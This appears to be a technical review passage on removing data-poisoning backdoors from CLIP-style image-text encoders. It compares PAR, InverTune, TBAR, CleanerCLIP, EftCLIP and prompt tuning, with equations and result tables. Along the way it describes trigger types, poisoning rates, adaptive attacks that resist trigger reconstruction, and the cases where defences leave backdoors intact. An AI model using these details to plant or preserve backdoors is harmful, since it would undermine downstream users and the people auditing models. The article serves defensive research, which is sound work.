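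Let I_j and T_j be the current embeddings of the j-th image and its caption, and let I_j^P and T_j^P be the embeddings from a frozen copy of the backdoored model. For a batch of N clean pairs, Singh and colleagues measure how far the image embeddings have moved by

$$S_I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j-I_j^{P}\rVert^2=2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\langle I_j,I_j^{P}\rangle$$

The captions have a matching distance S_T. Both distances start at 0 and can't exceed 4, which would mean that every embedding had reversed direction. The full loss is

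$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{1}[S_I\le\tau]\,S_I+\mathbb{1}[S_T\le\tau]\,S_T\right)$$

The symbol 𝟙[S ≤ τ] equals 1 when the distance is at or below the threshold τ, and 0 when it is above. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving the embeddings further away until they pass the threshold. After that, only the contrastive loss remains, which trains the model to match images with captions. If the contrastive loss brings the embeddings back below the threshold, training moves them away again. This happened for occasional batches until the end of training.

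The default threshold is 2.15. If c is the average cosine between new and old embeddings, then 2 − 2c = 2.15, so c = −0.075, an angle of about 94 degrees. In the models that Carlini and Terzis studied, two unrelated images had an average cosine of about 0.1. By that standard, a photograph's embeddings before and after PAR are less alike than the embeddings of two unrelated photographs.

The push can't start the movement by itself, because the gradient of S_I with respect to an image's embedding is 2(I_j − I_j^P)/N, which is zero when the two embeddings coincide. The contrastive loss on the clean pairs therefore sets the initial direction, and the push amplifies the movement. Similarly, in the classifiers of Wei and colleagues, moving further in the direction of ordinary fine-tuning removed backdoors that fine-tuning had left intact.

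PAR makes ten passes over 250,000 pairs in batches of 2,048, or about 1,200 updates. The learning rate starts high, at 3e-5, to move the embeddings quickly away from those of the frozen copy, and then falls almost to zero. Each update takes about as much compute as in CleanCLIP, since every pair also goes through the frozen copy. When Singh and colleagues cleaned a ResNet-50 model with the text backdoor, the contrastive loss rose sharply at first and fell after the embeddings reached the threshold. The attack success rate fell during both phases.

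### Why image-text matching can survive, and why a backdoor could too

Moving every embedding past a right angle sounds destructive, but zero-shot classification depends only on the cosines *between* images and captions. If one applies the same rotation Q to all image and caption embeddings, none of these cosines changes:

$$\langle QI_j,QT_k\rangle=\langle I_j,T_k\rangle$$

Reversing the sign of every embedding has the same effect. Both distances would be 4, the maximum, but the model would classify every image exactly as before. Matching can therefore be perfect even when the embeddings are far from the old ones.

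The backdoor would also survive if the embeddings of triggered images and banana captions rotated together, because they would match as well as before. A rotated copy of the backdoored model would clear the threshold with the same contrastive loss and its backdoor intact. Training could reach such a model by changing only the last matrix in each encoder. PAR's loss does not rule this out, and Singh and colleagues explicitly assume that enough perturbation destroys the backdoor.

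The early rise in the contrastive loss suggests that training does not find such a rotation. The push breaks the match between images and captions, and the model has to rebuild it from clean pairs. These contain no trigger, so the model cannot relearn the backdoor from them. How much of the backdoor disappears then depends on how much of it the push happened to break. This may well differ between triggers, and PAR's results vary a great deal.

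### What PAR removes and what it leaves

The table shows PAR's results on the same backdoored models. Each cell gives the attack success rate after PAR as a percentage, followed by the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Trigger | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | 6.3 / 4.2 | 0.1 / 4.1 |
| Striped patch | 42.4 / 4.6 | 50.1 / 5.4 |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 0.0 / 4.1 | 0.0 / 3.1 |
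| Striped overlay | 0.1 / 4.1 | 0.1 / 5.1 |
| Triangle overlay | 10.3 / 4.5 | 15.9 / 4.0 |
| Text overlay | 18.1 / 3.5 | 37.3 / 3.2 |

PAR left a lower attack success rate than CleanCLIP for every trigger, with similar accuracy. It almost completely removed the striped overlay, which still worked on most images after CleanCLIP with ResNet-50. But after PAR, the striped patch still worked on 42.4% of images with one model and 50.1% with the other. The success rate for this trigger had a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points over three runs on ResNet-50.

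Singh and colleagues present PAR as a defence without a bias towards particular triggers, but it also distorts its training images. It adds random noise to half of them and, independently, greys out a tiny square in half of them. Against the striped overlay on ResNet-50, PAR left an attack success rate of 18.7% with the grey squares alone, 0.2% with the noise alone and 0.1% with both. Noise therefore helped to remove a striped trigger, which is further evidence that a distortion need not look like the trigger to help remove it.

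Faintness may explain why PAR removes one striped trigger and not the other. In the trigger it removes, the stripes make up only 3% of each pixel's value, so an encoder that has to match noisy photographs with their captions can hardly rely on them. The striped patch is small but has full contrast, so noise would not hide it. This explanation also fits *InverTune*'s test of PAR on ResNet-50, where the broad waves of SIG still worked on 22.94% of images, compared with 0.16% for the Blended overlay. Singh and colleagues did not report running PAR without distortions, so it is unclear how much the push achieves alone.

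PAR's learning-rate schedule also accounts for part of its advantage over CleanCLIP. When PAR used CleanCLIP's schedule, the striped patch's attack success rate was 51.5%, compared with 62.3% for CleanCLIP at the same accuracy. This roughly halved PAR's advantage on that trigger. For the striped overlay, PAR's rate rose from 0.1% to 25.4%, still well below CleanCLIP's 61.8%, and PAR's accuracy was two points higher.

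### What a higher threshold costs

A defender can make PAR more aggressive by raising the threshold, as Singh and colleagues did on ViT-B/32. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Threshold | Average cosine to old embeddings | Striped patch | Triangle overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | −0.075 | 54.4 / 50.1 | 54.9 / 15.6 |
| 2.25 | −0.125 | 53.4 / 44.2 | 54.4 / 14.7 |
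| 2.30 | −0.15 | 52.3 / 40.6 | 53.8 / 12.1 |

For the striped patch, a reduction of less than ten points came with a two-point loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues report that a high enough threshold removes the striped patch completely on ResNet-50, again with some loss of accuracy. They chose a threshold of 2.15 because it gave about the same accuracy on that model as CleanCLIP.

Cleaning also lowers accuracy when the model has no backdoor. PAR reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's untampered ResNet-50 model from 59.6% to 54.3%. Routinely cleaning every downloaded model would therefore lower each one's accuracy by about five points.

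Repeated attacks lower clean accuracy further. After PAR had removed the striped overlay from a ResNet-50 model, Singh and colleagues planted the same kind of backdoor again and ran PAR a second time. They wanted to test whether pushing the model away from its re-poisoned state would push it back towards its original backdoored one. It did not, and the attack success rate fell from 98.0% to 0.1%. But clean accuracy dropped from 58.6% to 48.2% over the two rounds. PAR removes the striped overlay almost perfectly, so this result may not apply to the striped patch.

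Nearly all of these backdoors came from briefly fine-tuning a model that was already trained. Singh and colleagues also cleaned one model that was trained from scratch with a backdoor, on a million CC3M pairs, 0.05% of which had a noise overlay. PAR lowered the attack success rate from 91.3% to 0.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 5.9% to 6.1%. This is encouraging, but the model was very weak and the trigger was one of the easiest to remove. They did not repeat the test with stripes.

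### Cleaning with synthetic pairs

PAR needs clean pairs and works better with more of them. With the striped patch on ResNet-50, the attack success rate was 76.8% after PAR trained on 50,000 real pairs, 56.0% with 100,000 and 42.4% with 250,000. Clean accuracy was about four points higher with 250,000 pairs than with either smaller set. Singh and colleagues describe PAR as effective against this patch with 100,000 pairs, but that description is generous because the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

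A few poisoned pairs in the clean data weaken PAR but don't necessarily defeat it. When 50 of the 250,000 pairs carried the striped overlay, that trigger still worked on 10.7% of images after cleaning, compared with 0.1% when none did, and clean accuracy was almost three points lower.

Singh and colleagues cleaned ViT-B/32 with synthetic pairs from the SynthCLIP collection, using the default threshold. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

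| Pairs used for cleaning | Striped patch | Text overlay |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 real | 54.4 / 50.1 | 56.1 / 37.3 |
| 250,000 synthetic | 50.0 / 15.9 | 49.5 / 5.9 |
| 500,000 synthetic | 48.0 / 3.7 | 49.3 / 5.2 |

With 500,000 synthetic pairs, PAR nearly removed the striped-patch backdoor, which every other version of the method had failed to remove from this model. But the model's ImageNet accuracy fell by almost 12 points. Generated images differ from photographs, so training on them probably moves the model further from what it had learned, including the backdoor. Accuracy at retrieving captions for COCO photographs barely fell, so the loss may be specific to tasks like ImageNet classification.

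It is doubtful that synthetic pairs remove backdoors more *efficiently* than real ones. On ResNet-50, Singh and colleagues varied the threshold with both kinds of data and found similar trade-offs between accuracy and attack success, with slightly lower accuracy for the synthetic pairs. A defender who accepts the same loss of accuracy might do equally well with real pairs and a higher threshold. The last row of the table is also hard to interpret because there was no run with 500,000 real pairs.

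### Larger models, SigLIP and an outside test

The 2026 version of the paper also covers ViT-L/14 and SigLIP. The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Model and trigger | Backdoored | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, striped patch | 73.5 / 100.0 | 68.7 / 84.5 | 65.8 / 0.0 |
| ViT-L/14, text overlay | 73.7 / 99.3 | 68.9 / 83.4 | 65.2 / 17.0 |
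| SigLIP, striped patch | 74.8 / 99.8 | 70.2 / 56.8 | 70.1 / 36.6 |
| SigLIP, text overlay | 74.7 / 99.4 | 68.4 / 87.6 | 69.3 / 30.9 |

CleanCLIP failed against structured triggers on both models, so its weakness is not limited to small encoders. PAR completely removed the striped-patch backdoor from ViT-L/14, whereas with ViT-B/32 the same patch still worked on about half the images. Singh and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, but PAR lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy by about eight points, compared with five for CleanCLIP. Some of PAR's advantage here may come from changing the model more.

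SigLIP's loss has a different scale, so Singh and colleagues raised the threshold τ to 3.4, without searching for the best value. This corresponds to an average cosine of −0.7, or an angle of about 134 degrees. Both triggers still worked on roughly a third of the images, even though the target distance was much larger than for the CLIP models. This is another sign that distance from the old embeddings is a poor measure of how much of the backdoor has been removed.

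*InverTune*, which presents a rival method, also tested PAR. On ResNet-50, it reported attack success rates of 6.03% for BadNet and 0.16% for Blended, both standard triggers, close to the results of Singh and colleagues. The results differ sharply for BadCLIP, a 2024 attack whose trigger the attacker optimises on the model itself. On ViT-B/32, Singh and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 18.2% after PAR, while *InverTune* reported 76.37%, with accuracy about four points lower. *InverTune* gave PAR twice as many clean pairs, so a shortage of data does not explain the worse result. The poisoned models, target labels and settings also differed, and neither paper shows which of these made PAR fail.

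## Does it help to locate the backdoor before removing it?

Locating the backdoor correctly first can make removal more complete, with less loss of accuracy. CleanCLIP and PAR retrain the whole model because the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target label. A defender with a good estimate of both can train directly on triggered images and leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged. The defender can then compute the backdoor loss defined by Wei and colleagues, which ordinary fine-tuning can't use.

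Two recent methods try to locate the backdoor before removing it. *InverTune*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, estimates the target label, reconstructs a trigger and retunes the neurons that respond to it. Abdelraheem and colleagues estimate the weight change that carries the backdoor and subtract it. Both methods brought attack success rates below 1% for most triggers when the estimate was good, but after a bad estimate the backdoor can survive even though clean accuracy looks fine.

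### How InverTune guesses the target label

InverTune starts from a universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single pattern that makes a model misclassify almost any image one adds it to. Untampered models have such patterns too. Let r be the pattern, I(x + r) the embedding of image x with the pattern added, T_k the caption embedding for class k, and y the correct class. The defender looks for a faint r that maximises, on average over many images,

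$$\max_{k\neq y}\langle I(x+r),T_k\rangle-\langle I(x+r),T_y\rangle$$

This is the similarity to the best-matching wrong caption minus the similarity to the right one. The defender doesn't specify which wrong class to aim for, but in a backdoored model one is easier to reach than the others because the encoder has already learned to map images to it. The search for r therefore tends to end up at the target label.

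The defender then counts how often the model predicts each class with and without the pattern, and picks the class with the largest increase:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{k}\left[P_{\text{adv}}(k)-P_{\text{clean}}(k)\right]$$

The researchers tried this on OpenAI's ResNet-50 with six attacks, all with "mushroom" as the target class. SIG overlays regular waves on the image, BadEncoder alters only the image encoder, and BadCLIP uses an optimised patch. The table shows the increase in each class's share of predictions, in percentage points.

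| Attack | Mushroom | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 39.93 | 23.28 (echidna) |
| Blended | 61.06 | 4.76 (doormat) |
| SIG | 37.40 | 17.59 (agaric) |
| WaNet | 26.38 | 25.99 (agaric) |
| BadEncoder | 4.20 | 0.58 (pillow) |
| BadCLIP | 97.23 | 2.13 (agaric) |

The correct label came first every time, but the margin for WaNet was only 192 images out of 50,000. The top two labels in that case were mushroom and agaric, which is a kind of mushroom, so confusing them would have been a mild mistake. On an untampered CLIP model, the leading class changed from run to run.

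The paper also offers a proof that the perturbation has the same effect as the trigger. However, the proof assumes that the backdoor is the most efficient way to reach a wrong class, which is most of what needs proving. The paper's measurements fit a weaker claim, that the perturbation identifies the label well but does not closely reproduce the trigger. Images with the perturbation and images with the trigger both match the mushroom caption, but they form separate clusters in the embedding space.

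### Rebuilding a trigger and retuning the neurons

In the second step, the defender searches for a trigger that produces the guessed label. It consists of a pattern t and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each part of the image:

$$\tilde{x}=m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the photograph stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The search minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

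$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}=5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

The first loss is low when images with the pattern match the guessed label's caption better than other classes' captions. The second penalises moving an image's embedding far from its original position, the third penalises visible changes to the picture, and the fourth penalises a large mask. Together they favour the smallest change that still produces the label, which is roughly what an attacker also wants from a trigger.

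A reconstructed trigger doesn't have to look like the original to work. For the three patch attacks, the search produced a patch-like pattern in the lower right corner, where the real trigger had been. For the other attacks, it produced irregular patterns. The reconstructed triggers worked on 76 to 91% of images, 4 to 9 percentage points less than the originals.

A defender can measure that rate without knowing the real trigger, so it is a useful check. The same search on an untampered model, run for two different labels, produced patterns that worked on only 0.06% and 0.17% of images. A reconstruction that works is therefore some evidence that a backdoor exists, though two labels on one model are a small sample.

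The third step finds the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger. For each layer, the defender averages the activations over clean images and over the same images with the trigger, and computes

$$d=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{trig}}\rVert}{\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

A layer counts as affected if its d is more than one standard deviation above the mean. In the ResNet-50 with BadCLIP, d was 1.38 in the last of the four stages and below 0.18 in the other three. In ViT-B/32, the fourth and fifth of twelve blocks were affected. Within each affected layer, a clustering algorithm splits the neurons into two groups by how much the trigger changes them, and the defender selects the group with the larger changes.

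Only these neurons then receive updates. Let a_i be the activation of neuron i, C the set of selected neurons, and I^P the image encoder before the repair. The loss is

$$\sum_{i\in C}\lVert a_i(x)-a_i(\tilde{x})\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert\langle I(x),T\rangle-\langle I^{P}(x),T\rangle\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the neurons to respond to a photograph in the same way with and without the trigger. The second keeps the similarities between ordinary images and captions close to their old values. When the second term's weight, β, was set to 0, clean accuracy fell to 0.12%, since neurons that respond to nothing also satisfy the first term. At the default β of 0.5, the BadCLIP model had 55.25% accuracy and a 0.49% attack success rate. Raising β to 1.75 increased accuracy to 57.00% but also increased the attack success rate to 10.65%.

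This tuning takes 200 updates on a single batch of 64 images. The perturbation and the reconstruction require more data, and the researchers used 50,000 ImageNet training images for them. The whole procedure takes about two hours on one consumer graphics card, and the reconstruction accounts for half of that time.

### What InverTune achieves

The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent, for the ResNet-50 models.

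| Attack | Backdoored | After InverTune |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 58.21 / 87.73 | 56.12 / 0.02 |
| Blended | 58.74 / 96.35 | 53.50 / 0.14 |
| SIG | 58.30 / 82.57 | 54.27 / 0.28 |
| WaNet | 58.64 / 96.18 | 54.76 / 0.09 |
| BadEncoder | 53.10 / 80.13 | 55.84 / 1.02 |
| BadCLIP | 58.32 / 98.36 | 55.25 / 0.49 |

These attack success rates are much lower than those for the same models after CleanCLIP, when BadCLIP, for example, still worked on 75.17% of images. Accuracy was also higher in every case. Some figures are slightly uncertain because another table in the paper gives 0.03% for SIG and 0.02% for BadEncoder, but these differences don't change the conclusion.

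The loss of accuracy depends on the encoder. For BadCLIP, it was about three points on ResNet-50, the figure in the abstract, but six on ViT-B/32 and seven on ViT-B/16. The ImageNet images used for the repair also resemble the test images, but this doesn't seem to have inflated the results much, since the model remained almost as good at finding captions for COCO photographs. Averaged over the six attacks, the right caption was among its first ten choices for 71.0% of images before the repair and 69.5% after.

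*InverTune* claims to need a tenth of the clean data that other methods need, but it gave each of those methods 500,000 pairs, five times the 100,000 in CleanCLIP's standard recipe.

A clearer advantage of InverTune is that it does little harm to a model without a backdoor. On untampered CLIP, it lowered accuracy from 59.69% to about 59.1%, while PAR lowered it by more than five points. A defender who isn't sure whether a downloaded model has a backdoor could therefore run InverTune as a precaution.

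A model with several backdoors is harder to repair. When a model had four BadCLIP triggers, each with its own target label, three of them still worked on 21 to 23% of images after one round of tuning. A second round brought all four below 2.5%, and the two rounds together lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. A defender could not have known from the clean accuracy after the first round, 56.43%, that a second was necessary.

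The researchers also tested attackers who know the method and train the model to make its trigger hard to reconstruct. In the more successful of two attempts, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 63.51% of images, versus 99.34% for the real one. Tuning on this imperfect copy still reduced the real trigger's success rate to 0.01%. Neither attempt was designed to mislead the first step, guessing the label, which the later steps depend on.

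### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem and colleagues look for the backdoor in the model's weights. They build on task arithmetic, a 2022 technique that treats the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning as a vector, which one can add to a model to give it a skill or subtract to take the skill away. Their method, TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor Arithmetic), has four steps:

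1. Collect a "forget set" of image-caption pairs in which every image has the trigger and every caption names the target label.
2. Fine-tune the backdoored model on this set, which *strengthens* the backdoor.
3. Subtract the old weights θ_b from the new ones to get the trigger vector τ̂.
4. Subtract a multiple of that vector from the backdoored weights:

$$\hat{\theta}=\theta_b-\alpha\hat{\tau}$$

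Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the backdoored model and 0.52 after the extra training. Its entry in τ̂ is 0.02, so with α = 3 the weight in the cleaned model is 0.50 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.44. The defender tries several values of α on a small validation set and picks one that removes the backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

This is closely related to gradient ascent, which trains the model to do *worse* on the triggered examples. Let L_bd be the loss on the forget set and η the learning rate. After a single step of plain gradient descent, τ̂ = −η∇L_bd(θ_b), so

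$$\theta_b-\alpha\hat{\tau}=\theta_b+\alpha\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta_b)$$

which is a step of gradient ascent. The two methods differ over longer runs. Gradient ascent computes each new step from weights it has already disturbed, and nothing tells it to stop once the backdoor has gone. TBAR computes its steps while the loss is falling, then moves once in the opposite direction. In the experiments, one or two passes of gradient ascent could match TBAR, but further passes often caused a sharp drop in clean accuracy. TBAR was much less sensitive to the length of training.

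Subtracting the trigger vector can spare the rest of the model only if the backdoor has its own direction in weight space, separate from useful knowledge. Abdelraheem and colleagues call this disentanglement. To test it, they defined the "clean" direction as what remains of the fine-tuning change after subtracting the trigger vector, and found that the two directions hardly interfere with each other. The test is partly circular, because they had already scaled the trigger vector so that subtracting it removed the backdoor.

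A transfer experiment gives better evidence. The researchers computed trigger vectors from a CLIP model they had fine-tuned and poisoned on ImageNet, with "orange" as the target label. They then subtracted these vectors from models trained on SUN397, a set of scene photographs, with the same triggers but the target label "river". The attack success rate fell from 91.20% to 0.99% for BadNet and from 99.80% to 1.72% for WaNet. The vectors therefore capture a response to the trigger that doesn't depend on the label or the dataset. However, they don't always isolate that response. For Blended, the attack success rate fell to 5.08%, but accuracy also dropped from 74.81% to 62.91%.

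### Results with a known and an estimated trigger

In the main experiments, TBAR needs 1,500 triggered pairs, plus 5,000 labelled ImageNet photographs to choose α. A defender could make the pairs by adding the trigger to ordinary images, but only after someone has identified the trigger and the target label.

For a defender without this knowledge, the researchers combine TBAR with DECREE, a 2023 detection method. DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that gives all images similar embeddings. The defender adds this pattern to clean images, takes the class the model predicts for them as the target label, and builds the forget set from the guessed pattern and label.

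Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent. The target label is "banana".

| Model and trigger | Backdoored | TBAR, known trigger | TBAR, estimated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadNet | 61.69 / 84.48 | 59.28 / 0.38 | 60.29 / 0.33 |
| ViT-B/32, Blended | 61.39 / 99.67 | 60.46 / 0.09 | 55.56 / 0.90 |
| ViT-B/32, WaNet | 61.32 / 93.12 | 60.14 / 0.05 | 56.85 / 0.64 |
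| ViT-B/32, SIG | 61.36 / 99.01 | 59.02 / 0.42 | 55.41 / 5.43 |
| ViT-L/14, BadNet | 74.89 / 99.93 | 74.16 / 0.14 | 74.26 / 15.28 |
| ViT-L/14, Blended | 74.76 / 99.94 | 74.25 / 0.19 | 73.68 / 1.20 |
| ViT-L/14, WaNet | 74.76 / 99.80 | 74.08 / 0.19 | 74.42 / 0.00 |
| ViT-L/14, BadCLIP | 74.83 / 99.97 | 72.67 / 0.14 | trigger not found |

When the trigger was known, TBAR almost completely removed every backdoor in the table and lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points. CleanCLIP lowered accuracy by about ten points on ViT-B/32. The difference was even larger on CIFAR-100, a task unrelated to the repair. After BadNet removal, zero-shot accuracy there was about 64% with TBAR, the same as before the repair, and 48% with CleanCLIP.

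Estimating the trigger made the results less reliable. On ViT-B/32, accuracy fell by four to six points for every trigger except BadNet. On ViT-L/14, BadNet still worked on 15.28% of images. Abdelraheem and colleagues write that TBAR with estimated triggers matches the clean-data methods on this model, but BadNet worked on 1.38% of images after CleanCLIP.

Choosing α is also harder when the trigger is an estimate. The estimated trigger stops working before the real one does, so a defender who stops increasing α at that point will stop too early. The researchers therefore increase α for about ten more steps, unless clean accuracy falls below a set share of its starting value (90% for ViT-B/32 and 98% for ViT-L/14). They could see that the extra steps helped because they knew the real triggers. A defender would have to trust that ten steps and the chosen accuracy limit also suit an unknown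 backdoor.

### What happens when the estimate is wrong

For InverTune, the target label matters more than the details of the trigger. The researchers ran the last two steps on the BadCLIP model whose target was "mushroom", but replaced that label with maillot (a swimsuit) and cardigan, which ranked third and fifth in the first step, and with bee, which they chose at random.

| Label used for the repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
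|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (correct) | 55.25% | 0.49% |
| Agaric | 55.70% | 0.97% |
| Maillot | 55.99% | 49.38% |
| Cardigan | 56.19% | 57.56% |
| Bee | 56.48% | 78.88% |

A closely related label worked almost as well as the correct one. With an unrelated label, the backdoor still worked on at least half the images. Clean accuracy rose as the repair got worse, so a defender who compared these five models by accuracy would choose the one with the strongest backdoor. A defender might be able to detect a wrong label during reconstruction if no trigger for it works well, but the paper doesn't report how well the reconstructed triggers worked for these labels.

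InverTune can only guess labels from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but an attacker can choose any phrase as a target. The researchers argue that the list will usually contain something similar, as agaric is to mushroom, and that this will be enough. They did not test a target from outside the list. A brand name or a person's name may have no similar class among the list's animals, tools and household objects.

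The first step, identifying the target label, can also fail when the backdoor is weak. When only 0.01% of the pairs carried the BadCLIP trigger, the attack worked on 1.30% of images and InverTune failed to identify the label. That success rate is low by the usual standard, but it still amounts to about 650 test images, compared with about 50 expected by chance. When 0.05% of the pairs were poisoned, InverTune identified the label and reduced the attack success rate from 65.53% to 0.05%.

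DECREE's estimate went wrong in a different way. For the SIG trigger on ViT-B/32, the backdoored model labelled images with the estimated pattern as "television" instead of "banana". The untampered CLIP model did the same, so the pattern triggered an existing quirk of CLIP. Abdelraheem and colleagues recovered the correct label by finding the class whose score differed most between the clean and backdoored models. This requires an untampered copy of the model, which a defender may have if the backdoored model is a tampered version of a public one, but not if the original training data contained the poison. The paper does not report the result of subtracting a vector based on "television".

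DECREE can also fail to find a trigger at all, as with BadCLIP, and then TBAR has nothing to subtract. The usual sign of a backdoor is that DECREE finds a much smaller pattern than it does in a clean model. On ViT-B/32, the pattern's size was 14.74% of the maximum for the clean model and 2.12% for BadNet. For WaNet it was 9.23%, a much smaller difference from the clean model than the "order of magnitude" the paper mentions.

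### Adversarial images and altered captions as substitutes

Reconstructing a trigger takes up half of InverTune's running time. Adversarial Backdoor Defense, which Kuang and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this step by using adversarial images in place of triggered ones. It computes a universal perturbation on the suspect model, then trains the model to unlearn its response to that perturbation. According to *InverTune*, the method has trouble preserving clean accuracy.

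An InverTune experiment tests the idea behind Kuang and colleagues' method, but not their training procedure. It replaced the reconstructed trigger in the tuning step with the universal perturbation from the first step. The real triggers then worked much more often, so teaching a model to ignore one perturbation that leads to the target label evidently doesn't make it ignore the others. BadNet worked on 23.24% of images, BadCLIP on 54.33% and Blended on 89.92%. Perturbations made separately for each image and aimed at the mushroom class lowered BadCLIP's rate only to 33.42%. With the reconstructed trigger, none of the three rates was above 0.5%.

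*CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) alters captions instead of images and adds a third loss to CleanCLIP's two. For a sample of clean pairs, software reduces each caption to its core ("dog chases ball") and makes false versions by replacing the nouns, verb or adjectives ("dog chases lamp"). The new loss trains the model to match each image with the true short caption and not the false ones. This is supposed to break the link between a trigger and its caption. The defender doesn't know which words the attacker used, so the software draws replacements at random from lists of 3,000 terms. CleanerCLIP is therefore a broader kind of fine-tuning that doesn't really estimate the backdoor.

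Xun and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's ResNet-50 with 500,000 clean pairs. Each row gives the attack success rate in per cent.

| Trigger | Backdoored | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 91.28 | 1.88 | 0.45 |
| Blended | 68.70 | 13.29 | 12.84 |
| SIG | 80.08 | 10.06 | 1.41 |
| WaNet | 91.83 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| SSBA (a different faint pattern for each image) | 50.08 | 3.87 | 1.06 |
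| BadCLIP | 99.27 | 69.87 | 17.85 |

Clean accuracy was between 51% and 55%, about the same as with CleanCLIP. The altered captions helped most against BadCLIP and hardly at all against Blended. But the BadCLIP comparison favors CleanerCLIP, because Xun and colleagues used knowledge of the attack that a defender wouldn't have. They altered 3,000 captions per pass for BadCLIP and 1,000 for the other attacks. Altering 3,000 every time would remove the need to know the attack, and it seems to reduce accuracy only slightly.

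The benefit against BadCLIP may not carry over to other encoders. *InverTune* reports that after CleanerCLIP, BadCLIP still worked on 21.16% of images with ResNet-50, close to the original result, 3.25% with the larger ResNet-101, and 64.60% with ViT-B/32.

### Finding the trigger in a picture

EftCLIP, the method of Hossain and colleagues, checks the backdoored CLIP's output against a segmentation model, which outlines objects in pictures. CLIP lists the objects in an image, and the segmentation model tries to locate each one. If CLIP lists an umbrella and the segmentation model can't find one, the mismatch suggests a trigger with "umbrella" as the target label. The method also crops the regions the segmentation model found and runs them through CLIP again to refine the list.

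Hossain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 model from scratch on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs. They report that the method detected the trigger in 87.4 to 89.2% of backdoored CC3M images and in about 90% of those from Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs. These rates cover only images with triggers, so they don't measure how often the method raises false alarms, which ordinary mistakes by CLIP or the segmentation model could cause.

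The method needs images that contain the trigger, because the two models' outputs don't differ on clean images. It suits a developer who still has the poisoned training data, or a service that can inspect suspicious uploads, but is of little use to someone who has only a downloaded model and clean image-text pairs. It also suits patch triggers better than warps or faint overlays, which have no outline to cut out.

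EftCLIP uses what it finds less directly than InverTune or TBAR do. It counts how often each label appears among the affected images, selects more clean pairs for the most frequent labels, and fine-tunes on them with CleanCLIP's recipe. If the target label is umbrella, the model is trained on more real umbrellas, but no example teaches it that the trigger is *not* an umbrella. Removal therefore still depends on the backdoor weakening as a side effect.

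### Prompt tuning leaves the backdoor in the weights

Prompt tuning freezes the encoders' weights and trains only a prompt. The prompt is a small set of vectors that an encoder processes along with its ordinary input, much as the words "a photo of a" accompany a class name. Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning (2024) learns prompts for the image encoder, and Neural Antidote (2025) learns text prompts for each class.

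Even if such a prompt brings the attack success rate to zero, the backdoor is still in the model because the weights haven't changed. The attack works again if someone deletes the prompt, or if a developer copies the encoder into another system without it.

A visual prompt can protect more uses of the model than a text prompt can. It changes how the encoder represents a triggered image, so it can protect any use of that image as long as the prompt stays in place. A text prompt changes only the class captions, which stop matching the triggered image, but the image's embedding stays the same. It therefore doesn't protect a system that compares images with each other or trains its own classifier on the image embeddings.

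Prompt tuning trains few parameters and is easy to undo, and it may be enough for a company that runs one fixed classifier and controls how people use it. It is less suitable for someone who wants to publish a repaired model. *InverTune* criticises Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning for needing precise settings, but does not include that method in its comparison.

Prompts can also carry a backdoor. Bai and colleagues' 2024 attack, which shares the name BadCLIP with the one above, works through learned prompts, so a defender who receives a prompt-tuned model has to consider the prompts as well as the encoders. CLIP-Inspector (2026) is a method for such models.

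### Comparing the requirements and results

The published scores can't be used to rank these methods fairly, because the experiments used different encoders, target labels and ways of planting the backdoor. Even CleanCLIP's score for Blended on ResNet-50 was 13.29% in Xun and colleagues' tests and 52.36% in *InverTune*'s, although both used 500,000 clean pairs and the same learning rate. The backdoor in *InverTune*'s test was stronger to begin with and was trained with ten passes over the poisoned data instead of five.

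The comparisons of InverTune, TBAR and CleanerCLIP are also limited to backdoors planted by fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model. That may favour TBAR in particular, since a backdoor added late could be easier to separate from the rest of the weights. Neither *InverTune* nor Abdelraheem and colleagues tested a CLIP model trained from scratch on poisoned data.

The brackets in the table show CleanCLIP's attack success rate on the same backdoored model, as a baseline for comparison. The change in accuracy is for BadNet.

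| Method and model | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InverTune, ResNet-50 | 50,000 clean images and a list of possible target labels | BadNet 0.02% (4.62%), BadCLIP 0.49% (75.17%); accuracy down 2.1 points |
| TBAR with known trigger, ViT-L/14 | The trigger and target label, 1,500 triggered pairs, 5,000 labelled images | BadNet 0.14% (1.38%), BadCLIP 0.14% (73.63%); accuracy down 0.7 points |
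| TBAR with estimated trigger, ViT-L/14 | Clean images and a trigger that DECREE can find | BadNet 15.28% (1.38%), BadCLIP trigger not found; accuracy down 0.6 points |
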